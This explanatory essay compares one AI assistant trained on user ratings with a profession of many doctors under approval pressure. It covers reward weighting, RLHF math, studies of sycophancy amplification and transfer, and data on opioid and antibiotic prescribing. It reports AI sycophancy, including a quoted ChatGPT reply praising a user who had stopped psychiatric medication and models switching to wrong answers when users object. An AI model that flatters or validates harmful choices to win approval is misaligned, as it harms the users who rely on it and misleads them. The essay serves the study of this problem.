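# One deployed AI model compared with a profession of many practitioners when both are rewarded for approval

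## What is being compared when one AI model is set beside a profession?

Doctors, teachers and service staff often receive ratings from patients, students or customers, and these ratings affect their pay, promotion or reputation. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT also collect ratings from users and use some of them to train the assistant. In both cases, a pleasing answer can be rewarded more than a helpful one. The big difference is that a profession consists of many people who each decide for themselves, while an assistant is one trained model, copied onto many machines, that answers everyone who writes to it.

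Suppose a man with a psychiatric diagnosis has stopped taking his medicine, feels better without it, and asks for support in staying off it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a similar reported exchange, in which a user wrote of having stopped medication and of hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Now suppose the man makes his request to 1,000 doctors, and then to one AI assistant 1,000 times, opening a new conversation each time.

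Suppose 100 of 1,000 doctors give a patient their blessing, and the assistant does so with a probability of 10% in each conversation. Over 1,000 conversations, the assistant's total will also be near 100, seldom below 80 or above 120. If the company retrains the assistant and the probability rises to 60%, about 600 of the next 1,000 conversations will end in a blessing, because one rule governs them all. For the doctors to reach 600, 500 who used to object would have to change how they practise, each for their own reasons and in their own time. One further update could return the assistant to 10%, but those 500 doctors would each have to change their habits again.

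The claim is that the number of separate decision-makers matters even when the incentive to please is the same. This could be true even if doctors resisted that incentive no better than models do, or gave the bad answer more often on average. But it does depend on the example's assumption that the doctors decide separately. A thousand doctors who all followed one employer's script would be much closer to a single decision-maker.

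### How companies train an assistant

An assistant starts as a language model, a program that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. To produce an answer, the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

In pre-training, engineers adjust the model's weights so that it predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of answering a request. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. ChatGPT's examples come from human writers or existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt,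 and the training system scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The scores come from reward signals, which are numbers that training pushes upward. OpenAI takes into account whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Evidence of whether users like a response can come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside it. User ratings may therefore be one factor among several, and outsiders often cannot tell how much they count. When OpenAI (2026) announced that its model GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback", the phrase could equally have meant that feedback went into a reward signal or that engineers had worked through a list of complaints.

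How much each signal counts matters as much as which signals there are. In the simplest scheme the developer multiplies each signal by a share and adds up the results:

$$R(x,y) = s_1 r_1(x,y) + s_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* the response, each *r* a reward signal and each *s* its share of the total. Suppose there are two signals, one for accuracy and safety and one for user ratings, and two possible answers to the man who has stopped his medicine. Advice to call the prescriber scores 0.8 for accuracy and safety and 0.5 on ratings. Warm praise scores 0.2 and 0.9. If ratings have a share *s* and the other signal has the rest, the advice totals 0.8 − 0.3*s* and the praise 0.2 + 0.7*s*. At a share of 0.5 the advice is ahead, 0.65 to 0.55. The two tie at 0.6, and at 0.7 the praise is ahead, 0.69 to 0.59. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how a developer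 who gives ratings a larger share can unintentionally change the model's behaviour, even if what users like stays the same. OpenAI suspected roughly this of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

Training produces a policy, the fixed rule stored in a model's weights that turns an input $x$ into a probability for each possible response $y$. Researchers write it as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the weights. A thumbs-down becomes data that the company may use when it next trains the model, but it does not change the policy during the conversation. OpenAI counted five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in about a year. The weights stay the same between updates, whereas a doctor who regrets an answer can behave differently with the next patient.

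### Approval pressure and sycophancy

Approval pressure is any arrangement where pay, standing or training depends on how satisfied the people served say they are. Their reports can miss later harm. The man who wants to stay off his medicine may be delighted on the day and in hospital six months later, but a rating given on the day records only his delight. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges a mistake of this kind, focusing too much on short-term feedback.

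Pressure to win approval affects professionals and AI models differently. A doctor knows about her scores and can decide to ignore them, and her conscience, her licence and the risk of a lawsuit all give her reasons not to chase approval. How much scores influence doctors and teachers in practice is an empirical question. In a model, training on ratings changes the weights directly, and any check on that influence has to come from other reward signals or from staff who review the model before release.

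Approval can also influence the decision to release a model. Before a launch, OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, and compares the groups' thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and product usage. A company that stopped using ratings in training would still be under approval pressure if it kept choosing between versions this way.

An approval-winning habit is behavior that raises ratings whether or not it serves the person giving them. Many such habits are harmless. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that made answers easier to read and less often overlong or heavy with bullet points. Users may well like that for good reasons.

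In a model, the harmful case is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Some descriptions of it are broader than others. OpenAI first used the words "overly flattering or agreeable", which suggests a fault of manner. Its longer account, published days later, added validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, which can hurt someone even without flattery. The broader sense is the one that fits the man and his medicine, since an assistant could endorse his plan in a sober tone.

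The Model Spec, as Georgetown Law quotes it, says that on objective questions the facts in an answer should not change with the user's phrasing. A tester can check this by asking whether it is safe to stop a certain drug abruptly, asking again with "I'm sure it's fine" in front, and comparing the facts in the two replies. Matters of judgement are harder to test, because the Model Spec calls for the model to offer constructive criticism and act as a firm sounding board, and reasonable people will disagree about how firm it should be.

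### What all users share, and what differs between them

Everyone who uses the same version of an assistant uses the same weights. By default they also share a system prompt, instructions that the developer places before the conversation to guide the model's behaviour and tone. They also get the version at about the same time. The GPT-5.5 Instant update of 28 May 2026, for example, went into both ChatGPT and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products, so a change in the model's behaviour can reach people who have never opened ChatGPT.

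"One model" is a simplification, because OpenAI runs several at once, such as the Instant and Thinking variants of GPT-5.5, and rival companies run their own. But only a few models are in wide use, and each serves a very large number of people.

The most basic reason conversations differ is random sampling. The program draws each response from the probabilities that the policy assigns, so the same request can get different answers. This variety is limited because when the man asks the assistant again, his new answer comes from the same policy, including any faults it has. If each new conversation has a 10% chance of giving him a blessing, he has a 52% chance of getting at least one in seven conversations. Seven doctors picked at random would give him about the same odds, but seeing them would take weeks rather than minutes.

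Each ChatGPT account also keeps its own chats, memory and settings, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Users can choose a personality, write custom instructions, and adjust brevity, tone, formatting and emoji level, which OpenAI lists in *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. OpenAI says these characteristics change the model's style but not its capabilities. According to its help pages, a request for Python code to calculate shipping costs still produces plain working code when the Friendly personality is selected, and a saved memory may override the chosen style if the two conflict.

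The system prompt *p*, the user's memory and settings *m*, and the request *x* are all inputs to the policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid p, m, x)$, which generates the response *y*. Users differ in *m* and *x* but share the parameters $\theta$, so a change in $\theta$ can alter the answers of users with quite different settings. A user who asks for blunt criticism may get less flattery than other users but still more than he did before an update. Personal context does not reliably reduce sycophancy either. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made it worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

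Different users can get different weights in two ways. In an A/B test, a small group tries a candidate model while everyone else keeps the current one, and the difference lasts as long as the trial. Companies can also keep older versions available. Administrators of business and university workspaces can switch on older models for a transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, and the list changes as the company retires models. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but stayed available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Shortly before that, OpenAI put its use at 0.1% of daily users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to retire legacy GPT AI models on ChatGPT despite expecting backlash*. This is far less variation than in medicine, where doctors who trained decades apart see patients in the same week.

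### The scale of use

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, put the company's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. Later that year, dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reported the same number for ChatGPT, along with more than 100 million paying subscribers. The company's figure was 500 million in spring 2025, so the audience for the default behaviour has more than doubled in about a year and a half. These are the company's own counts. At 2,000 patients per doctor, 1.2 billion people would need 600,000 doctors.

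Most of those people are not asking about medicines, and a comparison with doctors fits only part of what they do. That part seems to be growing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that Adam Fry, who leads the consumer side of ChatGPT, said early use was mostly writing and coding, and that over the past year users had moved into questions about health and finance, among others. In May 2025, OpenAI had already noted that many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier, and it wrote of "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

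### Three differences to test

If the number of decision-makers matters, it should show in at least one of these:

- Variety between practitioners. Doctors under the same scores may respond differently, so that a patient who meets one obliging doctor can still meet a strict one. This counts for little if the doctors turn out to be much alike, or if patients can easily seek out the obliging ones.
- Speed of change. A new habit has to win over a profession person by person, while an update can give it to every user of a model within days. Speed is an advantage when the company wants to remove a fault and a danger when it has not noticed one, so what matters is how long a fault goes unnoticed as well as how long the repair takes.
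- Colleagues to compare with. A doctor who hands out too many blessings works near others who do not, and their patients form a comparison group, people who did not receive the behaviour and against whom anyone can measure its effects. Once an update has reached all of a model's users, the company has to look for that group among users of older versions, in the remains of an A/B test, or among the customers of a competitor.

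## How much do professionals differ under approval pressure, and how fast do they change?

A thousand doctors count as a thousand decision-makers only if they would treat the same patient differently. These differences, which researchers call practice variation, are hard to measure because a doctor who prescribes more of a drug may have sicker patients. Emergency departments allow a fairer comparison because patients there usually see whichever doctor is on shift.

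*Opioid-Prescribing Patterns of Emergency Physicians and Risk of Long-Term Use* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared emergency doctors within the same hospital by how often they prescribed opioids, which are painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone. The patients were on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The quarter of doctors who prescribed opioids most often gave them to 24.1% of their patients, while the quarter who prescribed them least often gave them to 7.3%, although the two groups of patients had similar diagnoses and backgrounds. The 161,951 patients who saw a high prescriber also had 30% higher odds of long-term opioid use than the 215,678 who saw a low prescriber.

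*Emergency Department Attending Physician Variation in Opioid Prescribing in Low Acuity Back* (Hoppe, McStay and colleagues, 2017) compared 23 doctors in one large academic emergency department. All 943 patients had uncomplicated back pain, and the doctor who met them near the entrance sent them home without a scan, a procedure or an injection. Each doctor saw at least 25 of these patients. The share prescribed an opioid ranged from 3.7% to 88.1% across doctors. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' characteristics and for how many such patients each doctor saw, using a model that damps extreme rates based on few cases, the range was still 12.0% to 78.2%.

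Some of that spread would appear even if all 23 doctors followed the same rule. They saw an average of 41 patients each. If every doctor had prescribed with the same 58% probability, chance alone would have given their prescribing rates a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 8 percentage points. The observed standard deviation, before adjustment, was 22 points. If one AI model answered the same request under the same settings in 23 batches of 41 conversations, the batches would also differ by roughly 8 points through random sampling alone.

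Medical researchers mostly regard this variation as a fault. Hoppe and colleagues called it a major safety issue, since some patients probably got opioids they did not need while others went home in pain. It persisted even though emergency physicians' professional bodies already advised against opioids as a first choice for back pain. Variation among physicians protects patients from a shared mistake, but it also makes their treatment depend partly on which physician they happen to see.

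### What a pleasing prescription earns

Neither of these studies measured how much the doctors cared about ratings. To see whether approval pressure pushes doctors towards a habit, researchers have to link their prescriptions to their ratings. Antibiotics for coughs and colds are a useful case because many patients want them, even though viruses cause most of these infections and antibiotics don't work against viruses.

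English general practices that prescribe more antibiotics tend to have more satisfied patients. MDDUS's *Patient satisfaction ratings linked to antibiotic prescribing* (2015) reported on King's College London research covering 7,800 practices, 53.8 million registered patients and 33.7 million antibiotic prescriptions. Of 13 measures of prescribing, antibiotic volume was the strongest predictor of overall satisfaction in the national patient survey, but the effect was small. The researchers estimated that a practice prescribing 25% fewer antibiotics would score 0.5% to 1.0% lower on satisfaction.

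The same loss would lower the practice by 3 to 6 centile points in the national ranking. Practices' scores must lie close together, since a slight drop moves a practice below many others. A manager who pays by rank therefore puts more pressure on doctors than one who pays by score, even if both use the same survey. However, the study compared practices at a single point in time, and practices that prescribe freely may also please their patients in other ways.

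*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) examined individual visits in which a US company's 298 clinicians treated adults with colds or bronchitis by video. Patients rated their clinician from one to five stars immediately after 47,695 visits, about 70% of the total.

| What the patient received | Five-star ratings | One-star ratings |
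|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Another medicine | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| No prescription | 92.4% | 2.4% |

Five-star ratings give clinicians little reason to prescribe antibiotics. The share of visits rated five stars was 5.3 points higher with an antibiotic than with no prescription, but it was already 3.2 points higher with any other medicine, such as a nasal spray or a cough suppressant. One-star ratings are more worrying. About one in 41 visits without a prescription got the lowest rating, compared with one in 700 with an antibiotic, so an employer who acted on bad reviews would put far more pressure on clinicians than one who looked at averages. These figures compare visits, so they don't show whether the clinicians who prescribed most often had the best ratings overall.

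This company had trained its clinicians to explain why an antibiotic would not help. They prescribed almost 75% fewer antibiotics for colds than researchers had found elsewhere in telehealth, and over 95% of their visits still got five stars. *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, a review of trials, includes one in which 76.3% of patients whose doctors took part in a programme to prescribe less were at least very satisfied, compared with 63.2% of the other patients. Patients may want attention and an explanation as much as they want the drug.

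Prescribing opioids also raises patients' approval less than doctors tend to assume. Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy Do Not Change Patient*, studied keyhole hip surgery at a New York hospital. Each surgeon decided how many opioid tablets to prescribe until October 2018, when the hospital set a limit of 20. The average prescription fell from the equivalent of 33 oxycodone tablets to about 15, while patients' rating of their pain control went from 4.78 to 4.76 out of 5.

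That result is weaker than it looks. Only 25 of the 113 patients had surgery after the change, and ratings were so close to the maximum that they could hardly rise. The researchers calculated that the study could detect a difference of about 0.35 points. It would have missed an effect of 1%, the upper end of the estimate for English practices, which would be about 0.05 points on this scale. The study does make a large drop in ratings from prescribing less unlikely.

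Giving a patient an opioid sometimes seems to lower approval. *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration* (Donaldson, Heyming and colleagues, 2021) examined 15,895 visits to a children's emergency department in California in 2018 and 2019. Parents were more likely to rate the department 9 or 10 out of 10 if their child had received an opioid, while other painkillers made no clear difference. But the least satisfied parents were those of 17-year-olds who had received an opioid for mild pain. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that these parents feared misuse. The data come from one hospital, and most parents who began the survey did not finish it. If the explanation is right, what wins approval can change once the public learns about a harm.

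Doctors respond to what they think ratings reward, and they can be wrong. Bloom and colleagues cite a survey of emergency physicians in which half thought that patients were happier when they got opioids, and about 30% thought that satisfaction scores were higher. According to *Between Patient Pressure and Professional Responsibility*, researchers who analysed nearly 5,000 consultations in 18 European countries found that doctors were 4.4 times more likely to prescribe an antibiotic when they thought the patient was asking for one. A doctor can adopt a habit in the mistaken belief that it pleases patients, and a whole profession can share that belief. In contrast, a model trained on ratings learns from the ratings that users actually gave.

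### How quickly one doctor changes

Doctors might change slowly, since they train for years and then practise largely out of sight of one another. Molitor (2016) tested this in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* by following cardiologists who moved from one part of the United States to another.

Molitor used Medicare records of heart attacks from 1998 to 2012, covering 19,945 cardiologists, 3,089 of whom moved. Some cardiologists quickly send a heart attack patient for catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to find the blockage. Others start with drugs and wait. The share of patients who had the procedure within two days differed a good deal between regions, so cardiologists who moved often went to a place with different practices. Molitor compared cardiologists who had started in the same region and moved to different ones. Before moving,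 those bound for high-use regions had practiced no differently from the rest, so it is unlikely that cardiologists who favored the procedure had simply chosen regions that suited them.

If *O* is the rate in the old region and *D* the rate in the new one, the change in a cardiologist's own rate was about

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(D - O)$$

A cardiologist who moved from a region with a rate of 40% to one with 52% would raise his own rate by about 8 points. Nearly all of the change came within a year, and the remaining 4-point gap was still there eight years later. Cardiologists adapted about as much whether they moved early or late in their careers. When Molitor compared hospitals instead of regions, the shift was closer to four-fifths of the gap, and the 2018 published version of the paper gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8.

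This seriously weakens the idea that a profession changes slowly because its members do. A doctor can change most of a habit within months if everyone around her does things differently. The study covered heart attacks, where patients have no time to choose between doctors, and it did not involve ratings, so it does not show how fast doctors adopt habits that please patients. But a stricter doctor who joins a hospital where most doctors give patients whatever they ask for could plausibly be doing the same by the end of her first year.

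Cardiologists who moved to hospitals that used the procedure less kept more of their old habit than those who moved to hospitals that used it more. Molitor argues from this that missing equipment was not the main reason doctors changed, since it would have forced those at the lower-use hospitals to cut back. If harmful habits follow the same pattern, doctors pick them up more readily than they drop them, but that is a guess from one procedure in one specialty.

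### How quickly a whole profession changes

A cardiologist who moves joins colleagues who already practice differently. When a whole profession changes, each doctor is at first surrounded mostly by others who have not changed yet. This is one reason a profession's average behavior can change slowly even though individual doctors can adapt quickly.

In Molitor's data, the national share of Medicare heart attack patients who had the procedure within two days rose from 34.0% in 1998 to 57.6% in 2012, or about 1.7 points a year. The gap between high-use and low-use regions stayed roughly the same. The rise may well have been good medicine, and nothing suggests that patient ratings caused it. It is relevant here because the whole profession moved a long way in one direction while its members kept differing about as much as before.

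Grades at American colleges moved even more slowly. Student evaluations can affect a teacher's promotion, which gives teachers some reason to mark generously. Stuart Rojstaczer and Christopher Healy, in *Where A Is Ordinary* (2012), collected grades from more than 200 four-year colleges and universities, with recent figures from 135 of them that together enrolled 1.5 million students. In the recent data, 43% of all letter grades were A's, up from about 31% in 1988 and about 15% in 1960. The average increase since 1960 was a little over half a percentage point a year.

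Here too, average grades rose but differences between colleges remained. Private colleges gave more high grades than public ones with equally able students, and colleges focused on science and engineering graded more strictly than those focused on the liberal arts. Rojstaczer and Healy attribute the rise to instructors gradually lowering their standards. The grades alone don't show how much student evaluations contributed, since employers, graduate schools and competition for applicants also give colleges reasons to grade generously.

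A department that looked strict beside other departments in 1990 could therefore have been lenient by the standards of 1960. Anyone who compared it only with them would have missed the drift.

### How doctors failed together over opioids

Variety within a profession protects people to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Members sometimes make the same mistake because they went to similar schools, read the same journals or met the same drug company's representatives. Failures that tend to occur together because of a shared cause are called correlated failures, and a profession with many of them has fewer independent judges than members.

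The rise in opioid prescribing in the United States is the clearest case. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention measures the amount prescribed in morphine milligram equivalents, which adjust for the drugs' different strengths. By its figures, the amount per person more than quadrupled, from 180 in 1999 to 782 in 2010. Hundreds of thousands of separately licensed prescribers produced this increase.

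Drug marketing was one shared cause. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, in 1996 and sent sales representatives to doctors across the country. *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (Van Zee, 2009) reports that sales grew from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. An affiliate of the company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding the drug by presenting it as less addictive than it was. Doctors in Maine and Arizona who had never met could have heard the same false reassurance.

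Professional advice also encouraged more prescribing. Donaldson and colleagues note that guidelines meant to reduce untreated pain in children may have increased opioid prescribing. In the survey that Bloom and colleagues cite, emergency physicians named peer-reviewed journals and patients' expectations as the two leading sources of pressure to prescribe more opioids on discharge. Journals are supposed to correct individual doctors' errors, but they can also spread an error to all their readers.

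Doctors' habits vary with their training. Leventhal, Nathanson and Landry (2019), in *Variations in Opioid Prescribing Behavior by Physician Training*, examined 55,999 visits to one emergency department. Among patients who went home with an opioid, trainees from other specialties typically prescribed 108 morphine milligram equivalents, compared with 90 for senior emergency doctors. Some of the variation in practice is therefore between groups with different training, and two doctors from the same group may add little to each other's judgement.

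Patient surveys were also a shared influence, and people often blame them for the opioid crisis. Medicare's value-based purchasing programme ties part of a hospital's payment to a standard survey that, for years, asked patients about pain control. The first of these payments came in October 2012, after the amount of opioids prescribed per person had peaked, so the programme cannot have caused the earlier rise, though it may have made hospitals slower to cut back. Many hospitals were already using commercial surveys before then, and those may have contributed to the rise, but marketing and the campaign against untreated pain fit the dates better. The opioid case is therefore good evidence that professionals fail together, but much weaker evidence that ratings were the reason.

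Doctors differed in how much they prescribed opioids even at the peak. Barnett and colleagues compared high and low prescribers working in the same hospitals from 2008 to 2011, during the worst years. The CDC found that in 2015 the highest-prescribing counties still prescribed about six times as much per person as the lowest. A 2014 study cited by NUEM Blog's *Journal Club* found that 11% of emergency patients went home with an opioid prescription in 2005 and 13.8% in 2010. That national rate rose about 3 percentage points in five years, while the gap Barnett and colleagues found between high and low prescribers within a hospital was about 17 points. This comparison is rough because the two studies covered different patients.

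*Time trends and prescribing patterns of opioid drugs in UK primary care* found a similar mixture in Britain. Opioid prescribing for pain unrelated to cancer rose over 12 years, and regions, practices and individual prescribers still differed considerably after adjustment for the kinds of patients they saw. A profession's average practice can therefore shift even when its members differ widely.

Opioid prescribing in the United States then fell by almost half in eight years, from 81.3 prescriptions per 100 people in 2012 to 43.3 in 2020, according to the CDC. Governments and hospitals brought this about with measures that affected many doctors at once, which shows that shared influences can improve prescribing as well as worsen it. New York State limited first opioid prescriptions for acute pain to a seven-day supply in 2016, and the federal agency that runs Medicare issued guidelines in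 2017 to restrict how much its patients could receive. The New York hip surgeons were given their 20-tablet limit a year later.

### The size of the variation and the length of a shift

Doctors who work in the same place and see similar patients can differ severalfold in how often they prescribe opioids. In Barnett and colleagues' study, high prescribers gave opioids more than three times as often as low prescribers. In Hoppe and colleagues' emergency department, the highest prescribing rate was about six times the lowest after adjustment. So if 100 of 1,000 doctors approved a patient's plan to stop his medicine, some of the 1,000 would probably approve such plans most of the time, and many would almost never do so. A patient who disliked one doctor's answer could get a quite different one from another, for better or worse.

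The speed of a shift depends mainly on whether someone imposes it. A hospital limit cut the average opioid prescription by more than half within a year, and a cardiologist who changed regions made most of his adjustment in the same time. Changes that spread through a profession on their own took much longer. The share of doctors who approve of the man's plan would take about 30 years to rise from 10% to 60% at the pace of catheterization, and almost 90 years at the pace of college grades. Opioid prescribing grew faster than either, but even at that pace a rise from 10% to 40% would take about eleven years. These rates come from unusually large changes, which researchers studied because they were large, so an ordinary habit may well spread more slowly.

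The evidence on ratings is thinner. Patients rate doctors slightly higher for some unnecessary prescriptions, but good explanations seem to make up much of the difference when doctors don't prescribe. No study here followed the same doctors before and after their employer began paying them by satisfaction score, which would be the most direct way to learn how fast approval pressure changes a profession.

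## How does a habit that some users reward enter one model, and do all users then receive it?

A patient's rating can influence the doctor who receives it, but it does not change how other doctors practise. Ratings of an AI assistant can change the replies all its users get, because a company that trains on them adjusts the single set of weights it uses to answer everyone. The assistant might approve of a user's decision to stop taking his medicine partly because other users liked agreeable replies about their essays and breakups.

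### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people each had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to feel it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to think it gave the most useful advice.

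Developers usually train on many small judgements, and in these the preference for agreement is weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people picked the best of two or more answers. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user. Most often, the preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user equally. When they differed, the preferred answer agreed more in about 59% of pairs in two datasets and 52% in the third.

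Much of this agreement was deserved, since users are often right. The datasets differed when users were wrong. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who use the site to compare models. When these users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, they preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which collects judgements from annotators in five countries, annotators preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often, by 2.3 points.

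Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because people generally reward flattery. Who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge also matter. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from the person who asked the question, so it is closer to a Chatbot Arena vote than to an annotator's rating, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of who does the rating.

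### From a preference to a score

People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer and gives each one a score. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the probability that people prefer an agreeing answer *a* to a correcting answer *c* depends only on the difference between their scores:

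$$P(a \succ c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_c)}}$$

Suppose raters choose the blessing over the advice to call the prescriber 55% of the time. To reproduce that, the reward model has to score the blessing about 0.2 higher, which is ln(0.55/0.45). The blessing then has the higher score in every later round of training, even though almost half of the raters preferred the advice.

A majority for agreement does not always have this effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It proves that, when the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, whether it favors agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds, ln(*P*/(1−*P*)), over pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, where *P* is the probability that raters choose the agreeing one. Suppose raters choose agreement 55% of the time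 in nine of ten such pairs, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is appalling. The log-odds are about 0.2 nine times and −2.9 once, so their average is about −0.11 and correction gets the higher score on average. Strong rejection of a few terrible answers can therefore outweigh a mild preference for many flattering ones.

### How optimisation enlarges a small advantage

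Shapira and colleagues model training as a search for the policy with the highest reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the policy the developer started with, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A number β sets how hard training pushes: the larger it is, the less the penalty matters. The best policy then has an exact form:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

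Training multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score, and *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Now take a request in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. The model agrees more often after training exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

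Each side is an average over the starting policy's answers of that kind. Agreement grows if the agreeing answers have the higher average after each score is exponentiated, which gives extra weight to very high scores. If β is small, the condition reduces to a comparison of ordinary average scores. Shapira and colleagues call this kind of advantage for agreement a reward tilt.

In the simplest case, all agreeing answers have one score, $r_a$, and all correcting answers have another, $r_c$. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta(r_a-r_c)}$. Suppose that before training the assistant approves the man's plan in 10% of conversations, and that approval scores 0.2 higher than correction, the difference that a 55% preference produces. The values of β below are invented.

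| Strength of optimisation, β | Conversations that end in a blessing |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 13 | 60% |

Even when raters have only a slight preference, strengthening the training can thus raise the share of conversations in which the assistant approves the plan from 10% to 60%, with no change in the raters. The result also depends on the starting share. If the assistant had approved the plan in only 0.1% of conversations, training at a β of 10 would have raised that to 0.7%.

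The exponential also means that light and heavy training can move a model in opposite directions. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and one in ten scores 2, while every correcting answer scores 0.5. Agreeing answers average only 0.2, so light training, with a β of 0.5, reduces their share from 10% to 9.2%. Heavier training, with a β of 2, raises it to 20.6%, because the exponential then gives the few high-scoring agreeing answers much more weight. A developer who checked only the lightly trained model would think that training had reduced the problem.

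Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have such a tilt. They added a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge to the model's first answer, to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected him, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model scored it higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

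These reward models favoured correction on most questions, and whether training increases or reduces the flattery a user gets depends on the question. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no company has. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt towards flattery would be stronger when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief the answer endorses. Thumbs buttons fit this case well, because users rate the answers to their own requests.

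They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of each answer that agrees with one. In the example with the table, the penalty would be 0.2. To apply this correction, the developer needs to reliably detect such agreement during training, which is hard when an answer endorses a false belief only by omission.

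### How the habit reaches people who never rated anything

Training a model on a rated conversation changes weights that the model also uses to answer other people. Developers rely on this because nobody could rate an answer to every possible request, but it also means that an unwanted habit can spread from the rated conversations to quite different ones.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, a small open model that its developers had trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without using a separate reward model. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, then had the user object in 11 different ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time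 before DPO and 32% afterwards.

The training data contained almost no such objections. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 examples had more than one turn. In 11 examples a user corrected a fact, and in none of those did the assistant wrongly give in. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a detection method had linked to the habit had only a weak effect.

The cause was which model had written each answer. In about half of the data, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in when a user objected. A model trained on this half alone gave in 35% of the time, while training with the labels swapped reduced the rate to 0.6%. OLMo's developers wanted the larger model's better answers, but OLMo also learned its readiness to give in, much as a trainee may copy an admired consultant's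 brusqueness along with her technique.

Nobody in that case had rewarded agreement, so it shows how a habit spreads through weights but not how approval creates one. The effects of user ratings can spread this way too. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that in small models of about 7 billion parameters, a single user's ratings could change what the model tells everyone.

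### The stage at which the habit appears

If approval were the only source of sycophancy, a model should acquire it when preference training begins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, checked this on 13 versions of models from five families, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to release. They used multiple-choice questions from four datasets and tested two behaviours that other researchers often treat as one.

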